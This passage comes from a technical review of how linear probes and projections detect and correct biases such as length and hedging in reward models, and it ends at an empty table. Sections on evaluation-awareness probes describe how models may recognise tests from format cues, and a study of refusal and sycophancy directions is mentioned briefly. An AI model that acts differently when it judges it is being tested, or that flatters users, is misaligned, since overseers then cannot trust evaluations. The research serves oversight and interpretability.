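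Fine-tuning followed a different order, and the rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was only 0.63. Exact marks such as a fixed opening sentence or a random string influenced fine-tuning far more than their effect on the average activation would suggest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely changed the probe.

This contrast matters for reward models because they are made by fine-tuning. If two features always occur together in the preference data, the reward model may learn to reward one while a probe fitted to the same answers learns the other. In an earlier round with 21 features, reward models trained on preferences in which quality varied together with style learned to reward the same style feature that had won as a classification label. The gap between what a probe learns and what fine-tuning learns may be smaller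 in reward models, where probes usually read the last token. In three other models, a probe at the token where the model was about to answer reproduced the fine-tuning order with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for a probe averaged over the passage.

The main weakness of these experiments is that one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote nearly all the passages. The researchers also didn't match passage lengths in the training cells, as they did in the test cells. But length predicted the winner of a contest only 53% of the time, so it can't account for the ranking.

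### A feature that never varied in training

A feature that stays constant throughout the training data can't be correlated with the label, but it can still make a probe fail if the model also represents the exclusive or (XOR) of that feature and another. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true.

Suppose the model stores the product f·g along a third axis, with size m. The product is +1 when the two features match and −1 when they differ, so it contains the same information as their XOR. Now suppose that g is +1 in every training example. The product then equals f everywhere, which makes it a perfectly correlated spurious feature, and the difference of means points along (1, 0, m). In new data where g is −1, the product equals −f, and the projection becomes

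f·(1 − m²)

When m = 1, no signal remains and the probe performs at chance. The researcher never saw g vary and had no reason to suspect it.

Language models do seem to represent such combinations. In one experiment, LLaMA-2-13B was given true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated with "not". Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR), though a model has no obvious reason to compute this. The result depended on training. After the model's weights were randomly shuffled, the probe did no better than the 75% accuracy of a rule that answers yes when either word is present.

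The main reply is that these combinations are faint. In the same activations, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. If m is 0.5, the projection in the new data is still 0.75f, so the probe is less confident but still correct. That would explain why probes often still work after modest changes in the data. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. Transfer from plain to negated statements was worse, although XORs are only one possible reason.

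The argument applies to any direction computed from narrow data. Fein and colleagues computed their length direction from maths solutions alone, so the subject never varied. If a reward model also represents some combination of length and subject, the direction could weaken on essays or code, and no test on maths answers would reveal it. Varying the subject would address that one combination, but N features that are each present or absent have about 2^N combinations, so no dataset can vary them all.

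### How much of a probe's accuracy survives new data

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) measured the losses across more than 2,000 probes with their ProbeDrift framework. These are all uncertainty probes, which use a language model's internal signals to predict whether its answer is correct, so the figures don't transfer directly to probes for length or hedging. A probe scores 1 if it ranks answers perfectly by reliability and 0 if its ranking is random.

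For Llama-3.1-8B on short answers, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same dataset. The score fell to 0.46 when the probe was trained on a range of other datasets, including some of the same task. Training on a single other dataset of the same task gave 0.26, training on several datasets of a different task gave 0.35, and training on a single dataset of a different task gave 0.32. Several datasets of a different task beat one dataset of the same task, so variety seems to have mattered more than similarity in that comparison. The same was true for the second model, Gemma-2-9B. The probe was a small neural network, so the losses aren't limited to linear probes.

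The probability that Llama gave to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training, scored 0.57. The probe scored higher than this on familiar data but lower everywhere else.

Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the direction that predicted it differed between datasets. One would expect this if the probes relied on features that accompany correctness in one dataset but not in another, though the experiment doesn't identify any such features.

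In ProbeDrift, some design choices that made little difference on familiar data mattered a great deal on new data. Probes on the middle layer held up better than probes on the last layer, whose scores fell from 0.54 to 0.26 and then below zero in two of the harder settings. Averaging over the answer's tokens also worked better than reading a single token. The last layer and the last token were thus the less robust choices, although researchers who probe reward models have good reason to use them.

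### Designs that break the correlation

Matched pairs are the most direct remedy, but changing only one feature is difficult. A wordier solution usually contains more explanation. The hedging template of Fein and colleagues adds up to ten words, so a hedging direction built from it may also encode a little information about length.

A direction computed from contrasting pairs also depends on how the pairs are worded. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect from a model's activations whether it is facing a test or ordinary use. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, used the same task text throughout, and computed a difference of means for each of the 36 contrasts. Two directions from the same contrast, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine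 similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different contrasts averaged only 0.37, although all of them were meant to capture the same concept.

A hedging direction computed from one stock phrase may largely be a direction for that phrase. To find out, the researcher can write ten other hedging phrases and compare the resulting directions. Adding more tasks doesn't help with this, since a single task already gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the one from the full set.

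When a feature can't be cleanly edited in or out, researchers can balance the data. In a balanced two-by-two design, all four combinations of f and g are equally common. The average of g is then zero in both groups, so the difference of means in the worked case points along (1, 0) for any k. The product f·g also averages to zero in both groups, so the XOR of the two features doesn't affect the difference of means either.

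Probes for evaluation awareness are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' chat messages. Benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as four options marked A to D, and chat messages don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had another language model rewrite real users' requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every test written as casual conversation. After training on tests and real requests in both formats, the probe's error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and it recognised all the casual tests.

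She had already matched the two original groups for length, by sampling chat messages so that their lengths were distributed like those of the benchmark questions, but this did not remove the other confound. The four cells also came from different sources. The casual tests were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and the benchmark-style requests were machine rewrites, so the improved probe may partly have learned to recognise the sources. Her test examples for that probe came from the same four sources, so they couldn't rule this out.

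Each extra feature doubles the number of cells to balance, so ten features need 1,024. Partial balance sometimes helps. In the feature-strength experiments, adding one of the two missing cells to the training data corrected the probe or fine-tuned model on the other cell in 69% of pairs. It failed systematically when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the wanted one, and most of those failures involved behaviours such as lying.

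If the data already exist and are unbalanced, a researcher can compute the difference of means separately within each value of g, called a stratum, and average the results. In the worked case, both strata give (1, 0), even at 90% agreement. The estimate is noisier than one from balanced data because each stratum has few answers where the two features disagree. A thousand answers with 90% agreement give a direction only as precise as 360 balanced answers would, and at 99% agreement the equivalent is about 40. At 100% agreement, the method can't be used because there is nothing to compare within a stratum. Continuous features such as length have to be cut into bands, and variation within a band can still affect the direction.

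Both strata are necessary. Kumar and colleagues obtain a clean probe by training on examples with a single value of the correlated feature, g. This removes the correlation, but because g is constant, the probe is still subject to the XOR problem. One stratum gives (1, 0, m) and the other gives (1, 0, −m), so the product term cancels only when the two are averaged.

Researchers can also test the unchanged probe on examples where the correlation is reversed. Kumar and colleagues propose a score that divides the probe's accuracy on the minority of examples where f and g disagree by a clean probe's accuracy on the same examples. The score is the distance of this ratio from 1. In the worked case, a clean probe along (1, 0) gets 97.7% of these examples right. The difference-of-means probe gets 62.3% for k = 1 and 1.0% for k = 2, so the scores are 0.36 and 0.99.

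The same kind of test can also check conclusions about a model. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on synthetic pictures in which a spurious feature, such as a shape, was strongly negatively correlated with a label. They then examined the models using pictures in which the correlation was positive. A method that only correlated features with outputs identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly 18% of the time. Measuring how the output responds to small movements along a concept's direction was correct 92% of the time. These results cover six pairs of features and exclude two others, both involving position in the image, because the method had already failed on them without any reversal.

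A reversed test detects a problem but doesn't repair it. Like balancing and stratifying, it requires the researcher to think of g and label it.

### What to compare a probe's score with

Researchers can use baselines without first listing the features they suspect of misleading the probe. A baseline estimates how well the probe would score if there were nothing of interest to find, and different baselines rule out different explanations for its score.

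A probe can learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. No model represents these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on arbitrary tags, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, although the two were almost equally accurate on parts of speech.

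Accuracy on the control task also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on arbitrary tags drops substantially when the probe uses activations from a randomly initialised model. The probe evidently memorises words more easily when their activations are distinct.

A control probe can learn arbitrary labels that carry over to the test data only if they are tied to something that recurs there. Shuffling the labels of individual answers therefore gives a held-out AUC of about 0.5 almost by construction. A badly confounded probe will beat that easily, because shuffling removes the labels' correlation with the confound as well as with the concept. A better control preserves the correlation with the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed language models partway through their reasoning for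 whether they would reach the right answer, which depends heavily on how far along they are. It shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position, so a control probe could use position but nothing else. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. For hedging in a reward model, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels among answers of similar length.

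Text-only classifiers test whether the activations are needed. The usual version is a logistic regression on the word counts of each text, with rarer words given more weight (TF-IDF). *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this classifier and always guessing the more common class. How well a text-only classifier does depends on its features. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tried single words, word pairs, short runs of characters and prompt length alone, and the runs of characters did best. *Excess Separability* (2026) asks for the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of examples.

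The gap between word-count classifiers and activation probes varies by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 for sentiment and an activation probe reached 0.97, a difference the paper attributes to phrases such as "not bad". For toxicity, the word-count classifier's score rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000, so a comparison is fair only if both classifiers are trained on the same number of labels. The gap may also depend on the test data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-count classifier on synthetic conversations and found that it did significantly worse than an activation probe on new datasets.

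A simple count measures length and bold type exactly, so no probe can beat this baseline for those features. A probe with an AUC of 0.99 for length therefore provides no evidence of anything beyond the text itself. The probe is useful because it supplies a direction to use in further experiments on the reward.

The last baseline is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reports that a probe on BERT, another early language model, predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even when all of the model's weights are random. It recommends comparing results with those from a randomised network rather than with chance.

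A probe can score well even on a network with random weights. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on GPT-2 to tell which of two collections a tweet came from. One collection contained tweets whose emoticons had been removed, and the other contained tweets about chosen subjects. The probe reached 91.4% on the pretrained model and 86.9% on a version with random weights. Random layers scramble the words of a text but don't erase them, so a probe can still easily detect a difference in vocabulary. Probes for sentiment reached 86.3% on the pretrained model but only 57.8% on the random one.

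A probe whose positive and negative examples come from different sources can therefore score close to 87% without using anything the model has learned. However, neither this test nor the text-only one will detect a confound that only a trained model can recognise, such as the amount of detail in an answer.

A reward model can also be compared with the language model it was trained from, which is more informative than a comparison with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partially trained versions of a network among its alternatives to full randomisation, and the starting model is a natural choice here. If a probe for length does equally well before and after preference training, its accuracy doesn't show what the reward model learned from the preferences.

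## How can one tell whether the reward depends on a direction?

A probe can be accurate and free of confounds and still detect a feature that does not affect the reward. To find out whether the reward depends on the feature, researchers compare the probe's direction with the reward head, add the direction to the activations, or project it out. The layer affects what these tests can show, because at the last layer simple algebra determines much of the outcome in advance.

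### The three tests

The alignment test compares a direction v with the weights of the reward head, using their cosine similarity:

cos(v, w_r) = w_r·v / ‖w_r‖

A cosine near zero between w_r and v means that a step along v hardly changes the reward, at least if v is a last-layer direction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w_r and a random direction averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

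To test a direction v by addition, a researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv for several values of α and lets the model finish computing the reward. The plot of reward against α is a dose-response curve, and its slope is the change in reward per unit of v added.

Projecting out removes whatever component an activation has along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The researcher then checks whether the model still scores answers with the feature differently from answers without it.

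### What the tests measure at the last layer

Suppose v is a difference of means, computed from the activations that enter the reward head. Because the head is linear, the average reward of a set of answers equals the reward of their average activation. The constant b cancels, which leaves

w_r·(μ₊ − μ₋) = average reward with the feature − average reward without it

Call this gap G, and write D for the distance ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ between the two averages. The alignment is then

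cos(v, w_r) = G / (D‖w_r‖)

A researcher can measure G by scoring both sets of answers, without looking at activations. Alignment (the cosine) is therefore a behavioural measurement divided by the norms of two vectors. Whether it reflects a causal effect of hedging depends on how the answers differ. If they are matched pairs that differ only in hedging, G is the average effect of hedging on the reward. If the hedged answers are also longer, G and alignment both include the effect of length.

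Dividing by D can also change the ranking of biases. Suppose ‖w_r‖ is 0.5. Long answers score 1.2 points higher than short ones, and the two averages are 8 units apart, so the cosine for length is 0.30. Hedged answers score 0.6 points higher than direct ones, and their averages are 2 units apart, so the cosine for hedging is 0.60. Hedging ranks above length by cosine, although its effect on the reward is half as large.

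Adding a direction at this layer gives

r(h + αv) = r(h) + α(w_r·v)

This is a straight line for every answer and every v, even a random one. Its slope is ‖w_r‖ times the cosine, so the dose-response curve contains the same information as the alignment. In the length example, the slope is 0.15 per unit, so adding the full 8 units raises the reward by 1.2, which is the gap the researcher started with.

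Projecting out a direction p changes the reward to

r′ = (w_r − (w_r·p)p)·h + b

The intervention on the activations is thus the same as replacing the head's weights w_r with w_r − (w_r·p)p. If p is the difference of means, then μ₊ − μ₋ = Dp, and the new gap on the data used to construct p is

(w_r − (w_r·p)p)·Dp = D(w_r·p − w_r·p) = 0

The gap would disappear whatever p represents, even if p were a confound or the labels had been assigned at random. Fein and colleagues include a strength α in their version of the projection, which leaves a gap of (1 − α)G on the construction data, so a strength of 1.5 reverses the bias and halves its size.

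This result holds only for the difference of means. In the worked case with an unrelated feature, discriminant analysis gave the direction (0.88, −0.47). Projecting that direction out would leave about 22% of the gap for a head that reads only the first coordinate.

### Testing a projection on new data

The projection can only be tested on answers that weren't used to compute p. The difference between the averages of the new answers can be written as ap + e, where e is at right angles to p. The reward gap is a(w_r·p) + w_r·e before the projection and w_r·e afterwards. The projection therefore reduces the gap only if most of what the head responds to in the new answers lies along p.

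The projection can also overshoot. For example, if the component along p raises the reward of long answers by 1.2 points in the new data and the rest of the difference lowers it by 0.7, the model originally prefers long answers by 0.5 points. After the projection, it prefers short ones by 0.7.

Held-out answers from the same source are an easy test, because their averages differ in nearly the same way as in the data used to construct the direction. Answers on other subjects that word the feature differently are more informative. The researcher also has to check that the model still ranks good answers above bad ones, since the projection subtracts (w_r·p)(p·h) from every answer's reward and p may overlap with features that should raise the reward. Fein and colleagues ran both kinds of check, and their length and hedging corrections also worked on new data in several reward models.

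A last-layer direction is mainly useful for correcting the rewards of new, unlabelled answers. It adds no evidence, beyond the gap itself, that the reward model is biased.

### The dose-response curves in reward-lens

Nadaf applied the alignment and addition tests to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, he took contrasting pairs of answers, averaged the differences between their activations, and scaled the average to length one to get a direction. He then added between −2 and 2 units of each direction to the activation at the last token. The final two columns below show the slope divided by the alignment.

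| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope | Skywork ratio | ArmoRM ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 2.95 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 2.82 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 2.92 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 2.87 | 0.085 |
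| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 2.93 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 2.90 | 0.079 |

The Skywork curves are almost perfectly straight, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But the ratio of slope to alignment is close to 2.9 for all six concepts, as the last-layer formula predicts for any six vectors. His appendix gives the final layer as the default for extracting the directions and describes adding them at the same layer. If he had added them many layers earlier, six nearly equal ratios would be a remarkable coincidence.

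The ratios aren't exactly equal, plausibly because the model normalises the activation between the last layer and the head, which means it rescales the activation to a standard size and weights its coordinates. This makes the formula approximate for vectors added before normalisation. Steps of up to two units are probably small compared with the activation, so the curve stays nearly straight. For vectors taken after normalisation, the identities hold exactly.

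The Skywork slopes therefore add no independent causal evidence. They show that the head is linear, which was known from its design, and repeat the average reward gap in the pairs that defined each concept.

Those gaps are hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive alignments of similar size. The positive examples may share some other property that the model rewards. Nadaf also scored separate pairs of answers written to expose biases, and the Skywork model gave lower rewards to the longer, more confident and more flattering versions. He suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement but penalises flattery. The two sets of examples could equally have given opposite averages because both were small, as the bias tests used only two or three pairs for each of these features.

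In ArmoRM the ratios vary by more than a factor of two. The model has no single fixed w_r, so the alignment column uses the plain average of the directions for its 19 objectives, which isn't what produces the reward. Agreement and hedging have similar alignments with that average, 0.074 and 0.080, but hedging has nearly twice the slope. For a head like this, adding the direction shows how the head weights its objectives, which the alignment doesn't capture.

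### Earlier layers

When there are layers between the direction and the head, the algebra no longer determines the results. If, for example, an earlier layer has activation (x, y) and the rest of the model computes the reward as x + max(0, y), the head uses only the first coordinate, so the direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with w_r. But adding 2 units along it raises the reward by 2 if y starts at 1, and has no effect if y starts at −3. Since the dose-response curve at this layer doesn't have to be straight, a straight one would be a finding about the model.

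Projecting out the difference of means doesn't guarantee equal rewards here either. Suppose y is +2 or −2 equally often for answers with the feature, and always 0 for answers without it. The average of y is 0 in both groups, so there is nothing to project out, but the average of max(0, y) is 1 with the feature and 0 without it.

In earlier layers, a direction's alignment with w_r is a poor guide to whether the reward depends on it. Nadaf projected each layer's activations onto w_r and recorded where the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, this happened on average about 90% of the way through the network. Most of what the earlier layers contribute to the preference is therefore not yet visible along w_r.

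The same problem affects attempts to find which parts of a model produce the reward. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. The last activation is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all these blocks, so a method called attribution multiplies each output by w_r to get that block's contribution to the reward. Patching instead replaces one block's output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer and measures how the reward changes.

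Nadaf ranked each model's 64 blocks by the size of their attribution and of their patching effect, and found that attribution doesn't predict patching effects. The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, while a good predictor would have a correlation close to 1. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last layer's feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but the first layer's feed-forward block had the largest patching effect. Patching it changed the reward by 30.31 points.

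He explains the mismatch by redundancy, since other blocks can compensate for losing a late block but not an early one. The patching method may also exaggerate the early effects. It copies activations position by position between two different answers, so the tokens no longer correspond after the prompt. Replacing the first layer's output then largely scrambles which words the model processes, so a large change in reward is expected.

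Each of these correlations comes from a single preference pair per category, with three categories per model. The values range from −0.445 to +0.125, so the average of −0.256 doesn't establish that attribution is usually misleading in the opposite direction.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related gap in an ordinary language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, and removed 16 features at a time while the model judged statements true or false. Removing the features best aligned with a truth probe changed 6.1% of the answers. Choosing features by both alignment and activity raised this to 17.6%, compared with 1% for random features. Alignment measures a feature's effect per unit of activation, so a well-aligned feature that is usually weak or inactive has little influence.

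### Sufficient to change the output, or necessary for it

Adding a direction tests whether it can influence the model's output, while projecting it out tests whether the model was relying on something along it. A direction can easily change the output when added but have no effect when removed.

Suppose a model's behaviour depends only on the first coordinate of an activation (f, g), and a researcher has found the direction (0.2, 0.98), which is mostly a confound. Subtracting 10 units of this direction lowers the first coordinate by 2, which may be enough to change the behaviour. Projecting it out instead leaves a first coordinate of 0.96f − 0.20g, so 96% of the signal remains. The effect of adding a direction is proportional to its cosine with the direction the model uses, while the share of the signal lost by removing it is proportional to the square of that cosine.

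A 2026 experiment on language models, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, compared the two tests for refusal and sycophancy. It computed each direction by difference of means and by logistic regression. Subtracting the directions during generation reduced the behaviour in every case, and more so at higher strengths. Projecting them out gave mixed results:

| Behaviour and model | Difference of means removed | Logistic-regression direction removed |
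|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Refusal, Gemma-2 | Rose by 3 percentage points | Behaviour fell |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3 | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | Did not fall | Did not fall at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The proposed explanation is a confound in the difference of means, such as formality or sentence length. The test was to remove the direction of greatest variation within each class and recompute the difference of means. For Gemma-2, the old and new directions had a cosine of 0.54. Projecting out the old direction had raised refusals by 3 percentage points, while projecting out the new one reduced them by 17. For sycophancy in Llama-3, the cosine was 1.00, so the correction left the direction essentially unchanged.

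Based on these results, *A necessity check for linear safety probes* recommends the plain difference of means if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise. This rule gave the right answer in all 22 cases tested, but the threshold was chosen on the same cases. The reported AUCs are also inconsistent, since the text gives at least 0.91 for every direction while the results table gives 0.49 for the difference of means in Mistral. If 0.49 is correct, that direction never detected refusal, so its failure to change the behaviour is unsurprising.

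Removing a direction may also have no effect because its probe is weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested capitulation directions in three language models by projecting each direction out and counting how often the model flipped its answer. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing the one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish a threshold, but they illustrate that a direction can carry information about a label without affecting the model's behavior.

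### Removing a direction and removing a concept

When projecting out a direction has no effect, we can conclude that the model doesn't use the concept only if the projection removed the concept. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple case in which it doesn't. A model stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the model.

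Jiang tested this in small sequence models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. After he projected out a probe's direction, a new probe trained on the altered activations matched the original probe's accuracy in every configuration he checked. In one model, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new one's was 0.988. He recommends refitting the probe this way before interpreting any removal experiment. A second check is whether the direction accounts for more of the activations' variation than a random direction does. In one of his models it didn't, so removing it changed almost nothing and the lack of effect was uninformative.

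Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats on what remains until no classifier beats chance. In Jiang's models, this often removed most of the 128 dimensions. Removing one direction had eliminated at most 4.9% of the accuracy on two of the tasks, but removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases. Removing random sets of the same size eliminated under 4%, so the models had been using the information that INLP removed.

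*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same in every class. Better here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss such as the one used in logistic regression. For a concept that is either present or absent, projecting out the difference of means makes the two averages equal in one step. In the example with h = (y, y), the difference of means is (1, 1) scaled to length one, and projecting it out leaves (0, 0). INLP needs more steps because logistic regression finds a filter, and removing a filter doesn't make the averages equal.

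*LEACE* also derives the linear method that erases a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. With two classes, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, an overall average μ and an overall covariance Σₓ, it becomes

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣₓ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣₓ⁻¹δ]

The fraction uses the filter Σₓ⁻¹δ to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along the pattern δ. Ordinary projection uses δ for both the estimate and the subtraction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are equivalent if the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every coordinate.

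In the earlier worked case, the model stores f along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature g along (0.6, 0.8). Ordinary projection turns one unit of g into (0, 0.8), while the LEACE formula leaves about (0.43, 0.8). Suppose f is hedging, g is something that deserves credit, and the reward head uses only the first coordinate. Ordinary projection then removes all of g's influence on the reward, while LEACE keeps 72% of it.

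Neither method guarantees much beyond the data used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a logistic regression refitted on those same data after erasure will have an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction. Like the reward gap that vanishes by algebra, this is no evidence about new examples. A nonlinear classifier may still find the concept, for instance in how widely the activations spread, and so may the reward model's later layers, which are also nonlinear. *LEACE* therefore includes a procedure that erases the concept at every layer in turn, so that later layers can't rebuild a linear signal from what remains.

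Kumar and colleagues found that erasure methods based on a probing classifier can leave part of a concept in place and, in the worst case, destroy all the features needed for the main task, because the classifier is only a proxy for the concept.

Even a perfect eraser can distort the reward when labels are correlated. Suppose 30% of the hedged answers in a dataset are correct, compared with 70% of the direct ones, and a reward model scores correct answers 5 points higher whether or not they are hedged. Hedged answers then score 2 points lower on average because fewer of them are correct. Projecting out the difference of means sets this gap to zero. If correct answers still score Q points higher afterwards, hedged answers must now get a bonus of 0.4Q to make the averages equal, which is a bias in favour of hedging. The only way to avoid this bias is for Q to be zero, in which case the projection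 has erased the reward for being correct.

He and colleagues prove more generally that if a concept and a task label are correlated, no method can equalise the average activations both overall and within each task label while preserving a linear signal for the task. They propose equalising them only within each label, and test this on embeddings of face photographs and chest X-rays. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that the standard method had lost. In the hedging example, applying this method would mean grouping the answers by correctness and leaving the justified 2-point gap in place.

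## What have linear probes found in widely used reward models?

The most detailed evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who looked for the same biases in five reward models. For each bias, they computed a difference of means from the activations that enter the reward head, projected it out, and compared the model's choices before and after. Three of the models are second-generation Skywork models, successors to the one that Nadaf tested. They were trained with the same procedure, starting from the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) trained the fourth model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder.

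### Length

In the length test, each maths question came with a short correct solution, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one. The incorrect solutions average 184 words, close to the 171 of the short correct ones. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model gave a correct solution a higher reward than the incorrect one. A model that ignores length should do equally well with short and wordy correct solutions.

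| Model | Short correct beats incorrect, before → after (%) | Wordy correct beats incorrect, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| AllenAI | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa had little ability to judge the maths even before the length direction was removed. When the correct and incorrect solutions were about equally long, as in the short solutions, it chose the correct one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. It scored 83.7% on the wordy solutions only because the correct one was also more than twice as long as the incorrect one. Removing the length direction lowered that score to 46.6% and left DeBERTa guessing on both sets. If a preference for length had been hiding some ability to judge the maths,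 removing the direction should have raised accuracy above 50%, but it didn't.

The four newer models have the opposite bias and prefer short answers. AllenAI's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points when correct solutions became wordy, and the projection recovered 19 of those points without lowering accuracy on the short solutions. The change for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant. The projection equalises only average rewards, but rewriting may also make rewards vary more between solutions. That variation would lower accuracy even without an average preference for short answers, and projecting out a single direction would not fix it.

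It is harder to say whether this is a direction for length. The rewriting prompt included instructions to explain more, detail each step and add context, so the wordy solutions differ from the short ones in thoroughness and style as well as word count. They are also the only solutions that a language model rewrote from an earlier draft. The test solutions come from the same prompt, so results on them can't show which of these differences the direction represents. Testing on solutions padded with empty phrases would help, because the padding adds words without adding explanation.

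### Hedging and stated confidence

The hedging template from earlier gives a cleaner contrast because the hedged and unhedged answers have the same content. Fein and colleagues applied it to questions from four datasets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school maths. In all five models, hedging a correct answer made it less likely to score higher than an incorrect one. The drop averaged 22.6 percentage points, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After the projection, it was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

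The projection also affected how the models treat wrong answers. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated directly 0.7% of the time before the projection and 60.2% of the time after it. Its preference between hedged and direct answers also depended more on whether it could answer the question. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, Skywork-Llama preferred the direct version of the correct answer 74.3% of the time after the projection if it had ranked that answer above the incorrect one, and 23.1% of the time if it hadn't. Before the projection, the figures were 98.8% and 87.2%.

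Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the preference for hedging now follows the model's true uncertainty. The pattern holds on average for every model, though not on every dataset. The hedging phrase could also produce this pattern by simply pulling every answer's reward towards the average, which would lower high rewards and raise low ones.

These tests use the same stock phrase that was used to compute the direction. To check other wording, Fein and colleagues collected the 257 RewardBench2 cases in which the projection changed a model's preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a difference far too large to be chance.

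However, this comparison has no control. Any change that reverses a model's choice selects the answer the model had scored lower. If the model scores hedged answers lower in general, the newly chosen answers will tend to be more hedged even when a random direction caused the reversal. Repeating the test with random directions of similar effect would show how much of the 0.89-point difference is due to hedging.

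In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer. They recorded which label the reward model preferred on the correct answer, and correlated that preference with whether the model had ranked that answer first. A well-calibrated model should prefer "high" only when it ranks the correct answer first. They then computed a direction for each label and removed all three directions at different strengths, where a strength of 1 removes the full projection.

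| Model | No removal | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
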